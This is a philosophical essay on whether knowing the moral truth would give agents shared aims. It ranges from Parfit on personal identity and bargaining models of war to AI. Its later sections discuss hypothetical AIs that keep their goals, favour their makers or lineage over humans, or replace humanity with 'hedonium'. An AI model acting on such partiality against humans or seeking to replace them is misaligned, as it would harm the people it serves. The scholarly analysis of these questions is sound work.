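Part of Crisp's doubt about self-interest comes from an older puzzle. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick pointed out that an egoist who asks why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's can also be asked why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year. He can even be asked why he should care more about his own future feelings than about other people's. Sidgwick thought that followers of David Hume, who regarded the self as only a series of experiences, could not dismiss these questions, even though they seem absurd to common sense.

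Derek Parfit developed a broadly Humean view of personal identity in *Reasons and Persons*. He held that a person's survival consists in ordinary relations, above all psychological connections. For example, I remember some of what I did last year, I am carrying out plans I made then, and I have kept most of my beliefs and habits. Most of us assume that whether some future person will be me must have a deep, all-or-nothing answer, as it would if each of us had a soul, but Parfit denied that there is any further fact that would provide one.

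These connections come in degrees. A woman of seventy is strongly connected to who she was yesterday but only weakly to the girl she was at ten. She is linked to the girl mainly by psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of strong connections from one day to the next. Parfit, who had felt imprisoned in himself, found this view liberating. In a passage that Crisp quotes, he says there is still a difference between his life and other people's, "But the difference is less."

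An egoist can accept this account of the self without becoming any less selfish. As Crisp points out, the egoist can say that each series of experiences gives rise to special reasons to make *that* series go well, including its distant parts. But the account weakens the case for egoism, which rested mostly on the separateness of persons. If the boundary between one life and another is less deep than it seemed, that boundary supports a weaker bias towards oneself.

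Perhaps self-interest should also fade as the connections do. Suppose my own good should count three times as much as a stranger's when I am fully connected to the person who will enjoy it, and the same as a stranger's when I am not connected to him at all. If *c* is the degree of connection, from 0 to 1, a simple rule would give my future good a weight of 1 + 2*c*. My pain tomorrow would count about three times as much as a stranger's, and my pain in forty years, when *c* might be a half, would count twice as much. My aims would conflict with other people's less often over the distant future, but just as often over this week.

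Parfit discussed a boy who starts smoking although he knows it may cause him great suffering decades later. If the boy is only weakly connected to the old man who will suffer, it may not be irrational for him to care less about that suffering. Parfit suggested that we could instead criticise him morally, because the boy's relation to the person he is harming is now much like his relation to other people.

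Weakening the unity of a life can also create conflict. In another of Parfit's cases, a young Russian nobleman expects to inherit estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks. In middle age, he does ask. If people's reasons come from the ideals they hold at the time, the young man and the older one have opposed aims. An egoist who cares about himself and not others may find it hard to explain why he should not care only about himself *now*. A theory on which everyone should care only about their present self would give conflicting aims to the same person at different times, as well as to different people.

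Reasons to favour family and friends are mostly unaffected if personal identity is shallow. A mother never thought she was the same person as her son, so her reasons to favour him don't depend on a deep fact about identity. She might even conclude that her tie to him is more like her tie to her own future than she had supposed, since both consist in ordinary relations. Some obligations could weaken with time, such as a promise a man made when he was young, if he has since changed almost completely. But a relationship can last while both people in it change, and shared history or affinity could still be a reason to favour one's own kind.

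Crisp is also drawn to a more radical view, close to some Buddhist teachings, that there are only moments of consciousness and no selves that have them. Egoism would then be hard even to state, and so would parental duty, because there would be no parents. We could still say that it would be better if the world contained more well-being, but Crisp thinks that talk of actions and reasons might disappear as well. On this view there would be no opposed aims, but only because there would be no agents to have them.

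### A mind that divides

In Parfit's hardest case, surgeons transplant each half of Max's brain into a different body, and both patients, Leo and Ray, wake up with his memories, character and plans. Leo and Ray cannot both be Max, since they are two people and he was one. It would be arbitrary to say that only one of them is Max, so Parfit concluded that neither is.

If only Leo had woken up, we would say that Max had survived. It is hard to believe that the operation is as bad for Max as death just because Ray woke up too. Parfit therefore argued that psychological connection and continuity, rather than identity, are what matter in survival. Max has these with both Leo and Ray.

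An egoist who cares strictly about himself must say that Max has no selfish reason to care what happens to either patient. If the egoist finds this incredible, he can say that Max should care about people who will be suitably connected to him. But this makes self-interest a special concern for people who stand in a certain relation to oneself, just as love for one's family is.

Suppose that Leo and Ray will both need a treatment that only one of them can have. It would give Leo 20 more years of life or Ray 30. Before the operation, Max is connected equally to both and should want Ray to have it. After the operation, if each patient should count his own loss three times as heavily, Leo should want the treatment for himself, because his 20 years count as 60 against Ray's 30. Ray should also want it for himself. Leo has not changed his moral beliefs or stopped caring about Ray. An hour earlier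 there was one agent with one aim, and now there are two agents with opposed aims, like the duplicates with a single dose of antidote.

Leo might reply that Ray is so like him that he should care about Ray almost as much as about himself. If likeness is what matters, their conflict will be slight at first and grow as their lives diverge. But Parfit's connections run from earlier to later experiences. Only Leo will remember tomorrow what he does today, so he already has a tie to his own future that he does not have to Ray's.

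By contrast, if Leo and Ray both inherit Max's special reason to care for his daughter, they agree completely about what should happen to her, and would both try to get her a treatment ahead of some other child. Parfit's view could therefore reduce the special importance of the self and still leave families opposed to one another.

### Partiality that is both evolved and correct

For a realist, the argument from personal identity can at most moderate self-interest, so any hope of shared aims depends on evolutionary debunking. Suppose debunking undermines partiality but leaves intact both universal benevolence and the belief that suffering is bad. Informed people would lose their grounds for treating "she's my daughter" as a basic reason, and would favour their children only when this was best for everyone. Their aims would converge as their confidence in partiality fell.

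This would not fully support the hope that knowing the moral truth unites people. Kahane stresses that the origin of a belief can undermine our justification for holding it but cannot show that it is false. Partial reasons might exist even if nobody had good grounds to believe in them. If they do exist, these agents would share their aims because they had missed part of the moral truth.

So far, however, nobody has found a debunking argument that is selective enough. If we can trust our conviction that suffering is bad, we can probably also trust some of our convictions about our own children. Parents' love for their children evolved for reasons unrelated to morality, but parents may still have special reason to care for them. Ann and Ben could learn where their love came from, accept that it is appropriate, and still each want the treatment for their own child.

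Realists who take this position have to accept that our moral convictions are true partly by luck. A male lion who could reflect might be convinced that he should kill another male's cubs, and he might defend this conviction by assuming that it is true, just as we assume that we should look after our own children. The realist has to hold that the lion is wrong and we are right, although selection shaped both convictions without regard to the truth. But a realist who is sure that suffering is bad already relies on the same kind of luck.

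## How far opposed aims lead to fighting or to bargains

Ann and Ben each want the only available treatment for their own child, and their duties as parents may require them to want it. They could still let the hospital choose and accept the result. They could act against each other, each writing to the hospital to argue for their own child. Or one of them could break into the pharmacy. Their aims are opposed in all three cases, but only the break-in is fighting, in the sense of using force or destroying things that other people need.

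The economist Francis Edgeworth distinguished fighting from bargaining differently in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He used "contract" for cases where people act with the consent of the others they affect, and "war", in a wide sense, for cases where they act without it. A dealer who undercuts a rival is at war by this definition. But customers get lower prices and no property is destroyed, so it is better to distinguish competition from fighting.

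### Two groups and one resource

A simple model shows how far apart people's aims can be. It is only an illustration, since nobody can measure partiality this exactly. Suppose two equally large groups, North and South, have to divide some land, and the true moral theory tells each to count its own welfare *k* times as heavily as the other's. If North gets a share *s*, and u(*s*) is the welfare that a group gets from that share, North should try to maximise

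*k* × u(*s*) + u(1 − *s*).

South should do the same with the roles reversed. Edgeworth had such agents in mind when he wrote that another person's happiness might count "for a fraction" compared with one's own. Here the fraction is 1/*k*.

Suppose welfare rises in proportion to land, so that u(*s*) = *s*. North's total is then 1 + (*k* − 1)*s*, which rises with *s* whenever *k* is more than 1. Even if *k* is only 1.01, North and South each want all the land.

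The result is very different if each extra field does less good than the last. Let welfare be logarithmic, so that doubling a group's land always adds the same amount to its welfare. North's total is then highest when *k*/*s* = 1/(1 − *s*), which gives

*s* = *k*/(*k* + 1).

Each group wants 75% of the land for itself when *k* is 3, and 90% when *k* is 9. When *k* is 1.01, each wants about 50.2%, so they hardly disagree. A group can even have more than it wants. If *k* is 3 and North starts with 90% of the land, it should give some to South without being asked.

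How sharply aims conflict depends on how partial people are and on what they can do with more resources. A family soon has enough food, but some wants have no limit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of someone who thinks 2,000 blissful copies of himself would be twice as good as 1,000. A group that could always use more land to support more members might also never have enough.

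A group that wants most of the land can still do better by splitting it evenly than by gambling for it. Suppose *k* is 3, welfare is logarithmic, and the winner of a coin toss can impose its favourite division. North scores −2.25 if it wins and −4.45 if it loses, an average of −3.35, compared with −2.77 from an even split. North should prefer the gamble only if its chance of winning is above about 76%. This threshold rises only to 79% if *k* is 9, so even very partial groups have good reason to split the land.

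When welfare is proportional to land, the coin toss and the even split are equally good, and any loss from fighting makes the split better. Suppose a war would give each side an even chance of taking everything but would ruin a tenth of the land. If *k* is 3, the war is worth 1.8 to each group and an even split is worth 2. North and South should each accept any share above 40% rather than fight, so they can agree on any division that gives North between 40% and 60%. Two completely selfish groups would each insist on more than 45%, because neither would care what the war did to the other.

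### Trade between people who share a theory

People with opposed aims can sometimes make a deal that serves both. In *Moral Trade* (2015), Toby Ord imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering of farm animals, while Paul cares about global poverty and eats meat mainly because it is convenient. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he gives up meat. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind. Ord calls this moral trade, which he defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

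Victoria and Paul disagree about ethics, but Ord's definition also covers people who accept the same ethical theory if it gives them different aims. If Mary and Susan both believe that people should favour their own family, Mary should favour Mary's family and Susan should favour Susan's. Ord says this could give them opportunities to trade.

He does not describe such a trade, but another of his cases suggests one. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and her colleague Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam, which they both support. Similarly, Mary and Susan might each be about to pay a consultant £1,000 to polish their child's application for the same scholarship. If both pay, neither child gains an advantage. They would do better to agree to spend the money on their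 children in another way, even though each would still want her own child to win.

Ord pictures the options open to two people as points on a graph. Higher points are better on the first person's view, and points further to the right are better on the second person's. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is better on one view and at least as good on the other. One point is the default, which is what happens if they make no deal. People who trade freely will not accept anything they consider worse than the default, so a deal that benefits both must lie above it and to its right.

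Sometimes there seems to be no bargain that both sides would accept. Suppose Mary and Susan can spend an afternoon on their own projects, which is worth 10 to each of them, or team up on one project and get more done. Teaming up on Mary's project is worth 20 to Mary and 8 to Susan, and teaming up on Susan's is worth the reverse. Either plan leaves one of them worse off than working alone, so she would refuse it. But if they toss a coin to choose the project, each can expect 14, and if the opportunity comes up every week, they can take turns. They could also work on Mary's project while Mary switches some of her donations to a charity that Susan prefers. If the switch is 3 worse for Mary and 7 better for Susan, they end up with 17 and 15, which is better for both than the coin toss.

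North and South have less to trade when welfare is proportional to land, because every division of the land is then Pareto optimal and a bargain can only spare them the damage of fighting. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a related point about two people, Annie and Bob, who both value worship but disagree about which god to worship. Each might gain more from a deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment, than from a deal with the other. Similarly, sharing an agent-relative moral theory can make it harder for groups to strike a bargain. If each group wants as many of its own kind as possible, they need the same land and energy, whereas a group that only wanted a few beautiful valleys left alone would be easy to satisfy.

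When several bargains would be better than fighting, the parties still have to choose one. Edgeworth thought that people who could not get their own way might settle on the arrangement with the greatest total happiness, rather than something like "tossing up", because that arrangement stands out. Groups that knew the moral truth would be well placed to identify this arrangement, which in the logarithmic case is the even split. Edgeworth also noticed that sympathy narrows the range of settlements that people bargain over. In our model, North and South disagree about every division between 10% and 90% when *k* is 9, but only about those between 25% and 75% when *k* is 3.

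### Why bargains fail

If there is usually a bargain that both sides should prefer to fighting, we need to explain why people fight. In an example from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), two people can agree on how to divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of getting all of it. The fight is worth $30 to each of them, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon asked what could prevent rational leaders from agreeing to such a bargain.

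The two sides may disagree about who would win. If both were certain of victory, each would demand at least $80. They could correct their estimates by sharing what they know, but each has a motive to exaggerate its strength or conceal its plans. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had much better intelligence. But the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and if the Japanese had explained how they planned to win, they would have been less likely to win.

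Leaders misjudge both how strong the other side's army is and how much the other side is prepared to lose. North could use moral knowledge to work out how much South was prepared to lose, but not how strong its army was. If the true theory requires each side to count its own group exactly three times as heavily, and both sides know that the other will obey it, neither can pretend to care more than it does. But if the theory only permits extra weight up to that limit, South has to guess how much North will use, and North can bluff.

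Bargains can also fail when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose North is growing stronger and offers South half the land forever. South knows that North will be able to demand more in a few years, and no court or police force could stop it. South may therefore fight now, while it still has a good chance. Fearon points out that South may do this because it fears the peace it will have to accept when North is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

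The model in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) lets us estimate how big the change has to be. Suppose war would permanently destroy a tenth of what the land produces, and both sides care almost as much about the distant future as about today. If each cares only about its own share, South should attack now if North's chance of winning is about to rise by just over 11 percentage points. If each group also cares somewhat about the other, and welfare is proportional to land, the rise has to be (*k* + 1)/(*k* − 1) times as large, or about 22 points when *k* is 3. Concern for the other side makes this kind of war less likely, but a large enough shift in power could still cause one.

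Some goods seem impossible to divide, such as a life-preserver or a single dose of medicine. Fearon allowed that this could in principle explain a war, but he thought that states could usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argues that indivisible goods are never the real obstacle. If Ann would have a 60% chance of getting the medicine for her sick child by fighting Ben for it, a lottery could give her the same chance without anyone getting hurt, so both should prefer the lottery. The real problem is that the loser might not accept the result. If Ann lost the draw, her child would still need the medicine and she could still try to take it.

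Moorhouse and MacAskill add the problem of threats. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he thinks worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. If bad things matter more than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce, even a few executed threats might destroy most of the value of the future. People with the correct moral view may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they have to people who are more willing.

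Agent-relative reasons make it easy to find something to threaten, since everyone knows that parents care most about their own children. If Ann and Ben each give their own child three times as much weight as other children, any harm to Ben's child is three times as bad for Ben as it is for Ann. Ann would not want to carry out a threat against the child, but she could still gain by making one if Ben believed her.

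Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that superintelligent AI could make ironclad contracts possible, so that people would no longer have to trust each other to keep a bargain. But the technology that binds North to a promise could presumably also bind Alice to a threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* argues that credible commitments and the disclosure of private information could prevent some conflicts between advanced AI systems, but not those that result from poor coordination or from preferences that themselves favour conflict.

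### What a shared morality adds

So far we have supposed that North and South agree only about how each should rank outcomes. A complete moral theory would probably also limit what they may do to get the outcomes they want. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1955) argued that if there are any moral rights, every adult capable of choice has a right not to be coerced, except to prevent coercion, and is free to do anything that is not coercive or meant to injure others. On this view, two pianists who want the same place at a conservatoire may both practise as much as they like, but neither may lock the other in a room to prevent them from auditioning.

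If everyone respected a constraint like this, opposed aims would lead to competition but not to fighting. The constraint would also solve a problem that Fearon illustrates with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust a truce. If each knew that the other would never commit murder, neither would need to fear being shot in the back. But if the true theory permits people to strike first in self-defence, each might again have reason to fear that the other was about to strike.

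When humans and aliens both want the empty refuge, a ban on coercion favours whoever moves in first, because the others would have to drive them out. Both sides would therefore have reason to hurry. Many people also think that moral constraints can be overridden when enough is at stake. If people may injure an innocent person to save a hundred strangers, and may count their own kind three times over when deciding this, then they may do the same to save 34 of their own kind. MacIntyre's patriots have a duty to go to war when their community's survival is at stake, so if their morality is correct, learning the truth could make them more willing to fight.

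A duty to keep agreements would help solve the problem of trust. Ord notes that most forms of consequentialism imply that you should break a deal if nobody can enforce it, your reputation won't suffer and breaking it would do more good. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to lie or break a promise is a safer partner. Two parents with a strict duty to keep their word could agree to draw lots for a treatment, even though two impartial people who cared only about outcomes might not trust each other to keep a different bargain.

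But if Ross is right, other duties can outweigh a promise. Suppose, as before, that Ann's child would lose 20 years of life and Ben's would lose 30. If Ann lost the draw, her child's loss would count as 60 by her weighting and Ben's child's as 30, so her promise would need a weight of more than 30 for her to keep it. If Ben lost, his child's loss would count as 90 by his weighting and Ann's child's as 20, so his promise would need a weight of more than 70. Suppose the true weight is 50. Ann would then keep her word and Ben would not. Since they both know the moral truth, they would both know this before the draw, and Ann would have no reason to take part.

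North's promise to share the land might not bind members born later, who never agreed to it. A duty to keep agreements also need not cover one that Alice extracted from Bob by threatening his animals, so the duty would not necessarily make threats more profitable.

People who share an agent-relative theory can also recognise that their opponents are acting rightly. Ann can see that Ben is doing what a parent should, so she has no grounds to punish him. This could matter a good deal, because Fearon's argument that both sides can gain from a bargain assumes that they do not enjoy fighting for its own sake. People who think their enemies are wicked may be glad to see them suffer and may count their losses as a benefit of war. North and South would not have this motive, and they would have no wrong to avenge once they had settled who got the land.

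Still, the saner citizens in Broad's example recognised that soldiers on both sides had a duty to fight for their own country, but the war continued. Such recognition also rules out one peaceful way of ending a dispute. If Ann accepts that Ben ought to pursue his own aim, she can offer him a bargain, but she cannot honestly tell him that he ought to give way.

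## Predictions that future agents will converge

Several authors have asked whether advanced societies or artificial minds would come to agree on morality and act on it. They discuss at length whether there are moral facts, whether such agents would discover them, and whether the discovery would motivate them, but pay much less attention to whether the facts would give every agent the same aims.

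### Widespread, accurate and motivational convergence

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, or WAM-convergence. A surprising number of their early readers expected it and thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of figuring out what is valuable and achieving most of it.

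WAM-convergence requires agents to want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on after learning that something else was better, she lacks this motive.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think WAM-convergence is unlikely. If moral realism is true, they see motivation as the likely obstacle. They expect the correct moral view to strike most people as weird or even alien, and to demand things that people would not otherwise want to do, so people might agree about morality and still not act on it. If moral beliefs motivate by themselves, people may avoid learning truths that would move them to act against their own interests. If moral beliefs do not motivate by themselves, people may learn the truth and carry on as before. Great wealth might make generosity easier, but Moorhouse and MacAskill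 estimate that billionaires now give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn each year.

The motive Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind is a desire to promote what is good *overall*. People who shared this motive and had the same accurate beliefs about the good would rank outcomes the same way. WAM-convergence therefore includes shared aims by definition. That is reasonable, because Moorhouse and MacAskill want to know how good the future will be. But this definition also means that people could know the whole moral truth, act on it faithfully and still not achieve WAM-convergence. Broad's egoist, for example, knows what would be best overall and thinks his duty is to aim at something else.

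In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill describes future decision-makers who avoid all major moral mistakes and "are motivated to act to promote good outcomes". If the true moral theory requires partiality, avoiding moral mistakes will sometimes mean passing up the best outcome.

The essay discusses indexical preferences, which refer back to the person who has them, only in connection with subjectivism. On the simplest subjectivist view, one outcome is morally better than another if you prefer it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people care far more about whether they themselves starve than about whether anyone else does. Society cannot converge on everyone's preferences if those preferences are indexical. But a realist can hold that each person has special reason to avoid starving, whatever anyone prefers. The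 same obstacle would then arise under realism, and stronger moral motivation would not remove it. The essay's main text never considers this possibility.

Moorhouse and MacAskill come closest when they imagine a world where nobody aims at the overall good, but most people correctly judge what is best for themselves and pursue it. They ask whether self-interest could make the future nearly as good as possible, much as the pursuit of private wealth has made the whole world richer. They doubt it, partly because self-interested people would have little reason to create extra happy lives, and might create bad ones, such as those of digital servants, if they benefited. These people are in much the same position as Tom and Harry in their race. But Moorhouse and MacAskill treat self-interest as an alternative to moral motivation, and do not ask whether morality might sometimes support it.

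Moorhouse and MacAskill also give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that after countless years of reflection you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special importance. They doubt that you would spend the money as your more reflective self recommends. If reflection would undermine your reason to buy the present, buying it anyway might be a failure of moral motivation. But if Ross was right about special duties, reflection could confirm that reason. Perfectly moral people would then still buy presents for their partners, even when a stranger needed the money more.

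Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider how widely views would converge. Almost no beings with different preferences might converge, humans might converge only with each other, or many humans, aliens and AIs might all converge. They find it implausible that only humans would. Shared human preferences are too weak to lead everyone to exactly the same view, so if humans did converge, the cause would have to be something about the world itself, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view. Those arguments should also persuade aliens and AIs.

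The prediction that future agents will converge is convincing for moral beliefs, but it does not extend to aims. If the true moral theory tells everyone to favour their own kind, then humans, aliens and AIs could all accept it, and humans would still share more aims with each other than with aliens or AIs.

That possibility also affects the essay's practical advice. If nobody else would converge on your values, seeking power might look like the best way to get a future you value. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people should act mainly on the assumption that convergence is broad. They argue that the future would then be worth much more, and that ordinary efforts to protect or improve it would achieve more than seeking power would in a world without convergence. This reply depends on convergence in aims. If everyone agreed on a theory that required partiality, each kind might still have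 reason to seek power over the others.

### Conditions for a moral superintelligence

Some philosophers hope that a very intelligent AI would work out what is right and do it. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued along these lines against the fear that an AI with the goal of making paperclips might turn the whole world, including us, into paperclips. In their view, a superintelligent AI would be better than humans at ethics as well as engineering, so it should see that making paperclips is not worth killing everyone.

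Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI would judge any proposed change of goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, and would therefore usually keep the goal it had. He admits that this reply would fail if three conditions held together, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order:

- There is an objectively true morality.
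- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

Häggström is sceptical that all three hold. They correspond closely to the premises that there are moral facts, that well-placed agents come to know them, and that agents act on what they know. None of the three states that the true morality gives all agents the same aims, but Häggström assumes this when he works out their consequences. He pictures an AI's changing goal as a path through a space of possible goals. If the Tall Order holds, he thinks all such paths lead to a single point, "the goal prescribed by the objectively true morality". In a footnote, he allows that there might be several end points if morality lets agents break ties arbitrarily.

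There could also be several end points without any ties. Suppose the true morality requires every agent to put its own makers first, and two rival companies each build a paperclip maximiser. Both AIs start with the same goal, discover the moral truth and act on it, but one ends up serving the first company's staff and the other the second's. In our earlier notation, agent *i*'s path ends at T(*i*), so there are as many end points as there are different rankings in the table.

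This differs from the orthogonality thesis, defended by Häggström, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In the case of the two companies, the AIs' original goal makes no difference to what they end up wanting. Engineers could change the result only by changing facts such as who made the AI. Even if "put your own makers first" counts as a single goal, the AIs would agree only as Francis and Charles agreed about Milan, which each wanted for himself.

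In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) lists the assumptions behind the hope that intelligent AIs would be safe because they would be moral. This hope assumes that reason can discover moral truths, that these truths would be good for humans if AIs applied them, and that AIs that know about morality would base their decisions on it. Hendrycks thinks it would be folly to bet humanity's future on all of these assumptions being true.

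The assumption that moral truths are good for humans is independent of the premise that agents who accept those truths will share aims. Hendrycks points out that a powerful utilitarian AI might conclude that humans take up too much space and energy, and replace them with AIs that could enjoy more pleasure. Humans who accepted utilitarianism and lived by it would share this aim, even though it would be terrible for them. Conversely, if every AI had a duty to look after its makers, AIs might be very good for humans in general and still work against each other whenever their makers' interests conflicted.

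Hendrycks suggests that moral obligations may help AIs cooperate with one another but not with us, because we would not be similar, equal or useful enough to them. This is a prediction about how cooperation would evolve, not a claim about what is right. He also predicts a convergence in values that would make conflict worse by making AIs rivals. AIs that could edit their own values might come to care only about their own fitness, meaning their success at surviving and spreading, because competitors would displace any that cared about something else.

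In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) discusses what AIs would do if moral realism were true. She compares morality with mathematics, where humans, AIs and aliens should all accept a correct proof, whoever found it. If moral truths are like this, she thinks there is a decent chance that humans and AIs will align, though she stresses that free agents can still do what they know to be wrong. She concludes that an AI would conflict with human values only where our list of values was wrong.

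This conclusion depends on the premise about aims. If our list correctly includes "look after your own kind", an AI could accept this item, act on it and come into conflict with us even though our list was right. The comparison with mathematics allows for such cases. Two computers that had solved chess would agree on the best move for either side in every position, but in a game against each other, each would still be trying to win.

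Sekatskaya thinks that humans and AIs might also come to share values through evolution, even if realism is false. Any social species is likely to adopt a rule against killing members of its own group, because groups without one tend to die out. But if humans and AIs belonged to separate groups, this rule would not protect either from the other. Sekatskaya's own account of stable alignment adds a strong disposition to care for humanity, which would give humans that protection.

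Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, is less hopeful. Lu thinks that if there are objective moral facts, superintelligent AIs would be more likely than humans to discover and act on them. But their goals might be extremely alien to ours, such as spreading intelligence or stabilising galaxies. Lu adds that moral realism offers little help to humans who are unwilling to trust the AIs' moral decisions without question.

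Lu's worry is compatible with shared aims, since we too may have reason to want to stabilise galaxies and not be clever enough to see why. But if moral truth is agent-relative, an AI's goals could be right for the AI without being right for us. We could then trust its moral judgement completely and still have reason to oppose it, and an honest AI might tell us so.

*Eigenism* (2026) sets out an ethics for humans and AIs that includes partiality. It holds that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to, for example by a shared daily life, values or history, and so should give special weight to their children, friends and communities. One motive for the theory is that separate moral frameworks for humans and AIs would make cooperation "brittle from the start". A common framework might well help humans and AIs understand each other and strike bargains, but under this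 one, agents with different connections would still have different aims.

### Three lineages that accept the same theory

Hendrycks expects competition to favour AIs that promote their own survival and spread, and thinks millions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. Suppose this process has produced three lineages of minds, Red, Green and Blue, and that the members of each strongly favour their own. All of them have since discovered and accepted the true moral theory, and they want to act on it. They reach a new star whose energy can go to only one lineage. The energy would be worth 10 units of welfare to Red, 12 to Green and 15 to Blue.

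If the true theory is agent-neutral and tells everyone to maximise total welfare, all three lineages should want Blue to have the star. Their inherited favouritism is then only a temptation to do wrong, and they share an aim if they resist it. Fighting over the star would be the failure of motivation that Moorhouse and MacAskill expect. Continued selection would make this failure more likely, because a lineage that ignored the theory could take stars that obedient lineages had left for others.

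Suppose instead that the theory grants a prerogative like Scheffler's, extended from an agent's own interests to those of its lineage, with a multiplier M of 1. Red may then try to get the star, because letting Blue have it would be better by only 5 units overall, and Red would lose 10. Green may try too, because letting Blue have it would be better by only 3 units overall, and Green would lose 12. Red and Green may also stand aside.

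If morality permits partiality without requiring it, natural selection might still determine whether future agents are partial. Suppose that lineages that use this permission grow 2% faster per generation than lineages that give way to others, and that the two groups start at equal size. After 350 generations, the first group will be about a thousand times as large as the second. Nearly everyone could therefore end up partial without anyone ever having acted wrongly.

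The third possibility is that the theory requires members of each lineage to count their own lineage's welfare twice. Red should then compare 20 for itself with 15 for Blue, Green should compare 24 with 15, and Blue should compare 30 with 12 for Green, so all three have a duty to try to get the star. If it were worth 25 to Blue, Red and Green would have to let Blue have it. But the duty usually pushes the lineages in the same direction as natural selection did. Better moral education would not make them less partial, and it might make an unusually generous lineage more partial.

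A human who watched the lineages compete for the star could not tell whether they were doing their duty, using a moral permission or ignoring an impartial theory. Asking them would not help much, because minds with this history would probably find a theory that favors partiality attractive whether or not it was true. Debunkers raise the same worry about human parents.

### "Humanity forever" and the "worthy successor"

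In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Moorhouse contrasts two attitudes to the long-term future. The first, which Moorhouse calls a "humanity forever" view, is roughly that great futures are recognisably human in their values. To people who hold this view, a future run by AI successors might seem empty of everything we care about, even if the successors reflected carefully and did nothing humans would find offensive. Other people think that great futures must differ radically from humanity today in their values, and perhaps also in who lives there. Moorhouse's example is Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor".

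Moorhouse describes both as views about which futures are great, which suggests that both are claims about what is good. If so, they contradict each other. But "humanity forever" is hard to accept as a claim about what is good for the world as a whole, because it implies that an AI that knew the moral truth would also want the future to stay human. It is more plausible as a claim about what humans have reason to want. To find out which claim people mean, we can ask them what a well-informed AI should want. If they think such an AI could rightly prefer a future for its own kind, they are talking about humans' reasons.

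The "worthy successor" view sounds more like a claim about what is good, but some of its supporters may also be relying on a special relationship. If equally worthy minds arrived from another planet, someone who cares only about worthiness should welcome them as much as minds that humans had created. A supporter who would welcome only our own creations is thinking more like a parent. *Eigenism* could support this attitude, since it counts a child's carrying on a parent's values as a form of connection, and an artificial mind could presumably carry on human values too. Humans might then have more reason to favour some AIs than human strangers.

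If one view is about what is good and the other is about what humans have reason to want, both could be true. The successors' future might be better, and humans might still have special reason to prefer a human one. How humans should act would then depend on how strong that reason was.

Häggström discusses a dilemma of this sort from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). If only pleasure has value, the best use of matter is to turn it into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so a moral AI would have strong reason to replace us. If its designers could choose its values, they would have to choose between what was best for humanity and what was best for the universe. Bostrom suggested letting the AI convert almost everything but keep a small preserve for us, such as the Milky Way, which would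 still leave a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium.

If utilitarianism is the whole truth about our reasons, there is no dilemma, and keeping even one galaxy would be wrong. The compromise makes more sense if we are unsure about utilitarianism or have some special reason to favour humanity. A prerogative might seem to protect the preserve easily, since it is such a tiny part of the universe, but on Scheffler's test its size makes no difference. Let a galaxy full of human life be worth 1 unit and a galaxy of hedonium be worth *h*. Giving up the preserve would make the universe better by *h* − 1 and cost humanity 1, so humans may keep it only if

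*h* − 1 ≤ M.

If hedonium were a million times as good as human life, M would have to be almost a million.

Moorhouse also lists some ways a person could coherently be content with a future guided mostly by values other than their own, though he thinks these may be harder to defend than they first appear. One is to value whatever is ultimately valuable and trust the future to converge on it. That trust assumes future agents will both know what is valuable and aim to promote it. Another is to want only one's own "neck of the woods" to go as one wishes, as long as the rest of the future avoids anything morally repugnant. This attitude gives different people different aims, but those aims need not conflict. If humans wanted only the Milky Way and AIs wanted only the other galaxies, both could get what they wanted.
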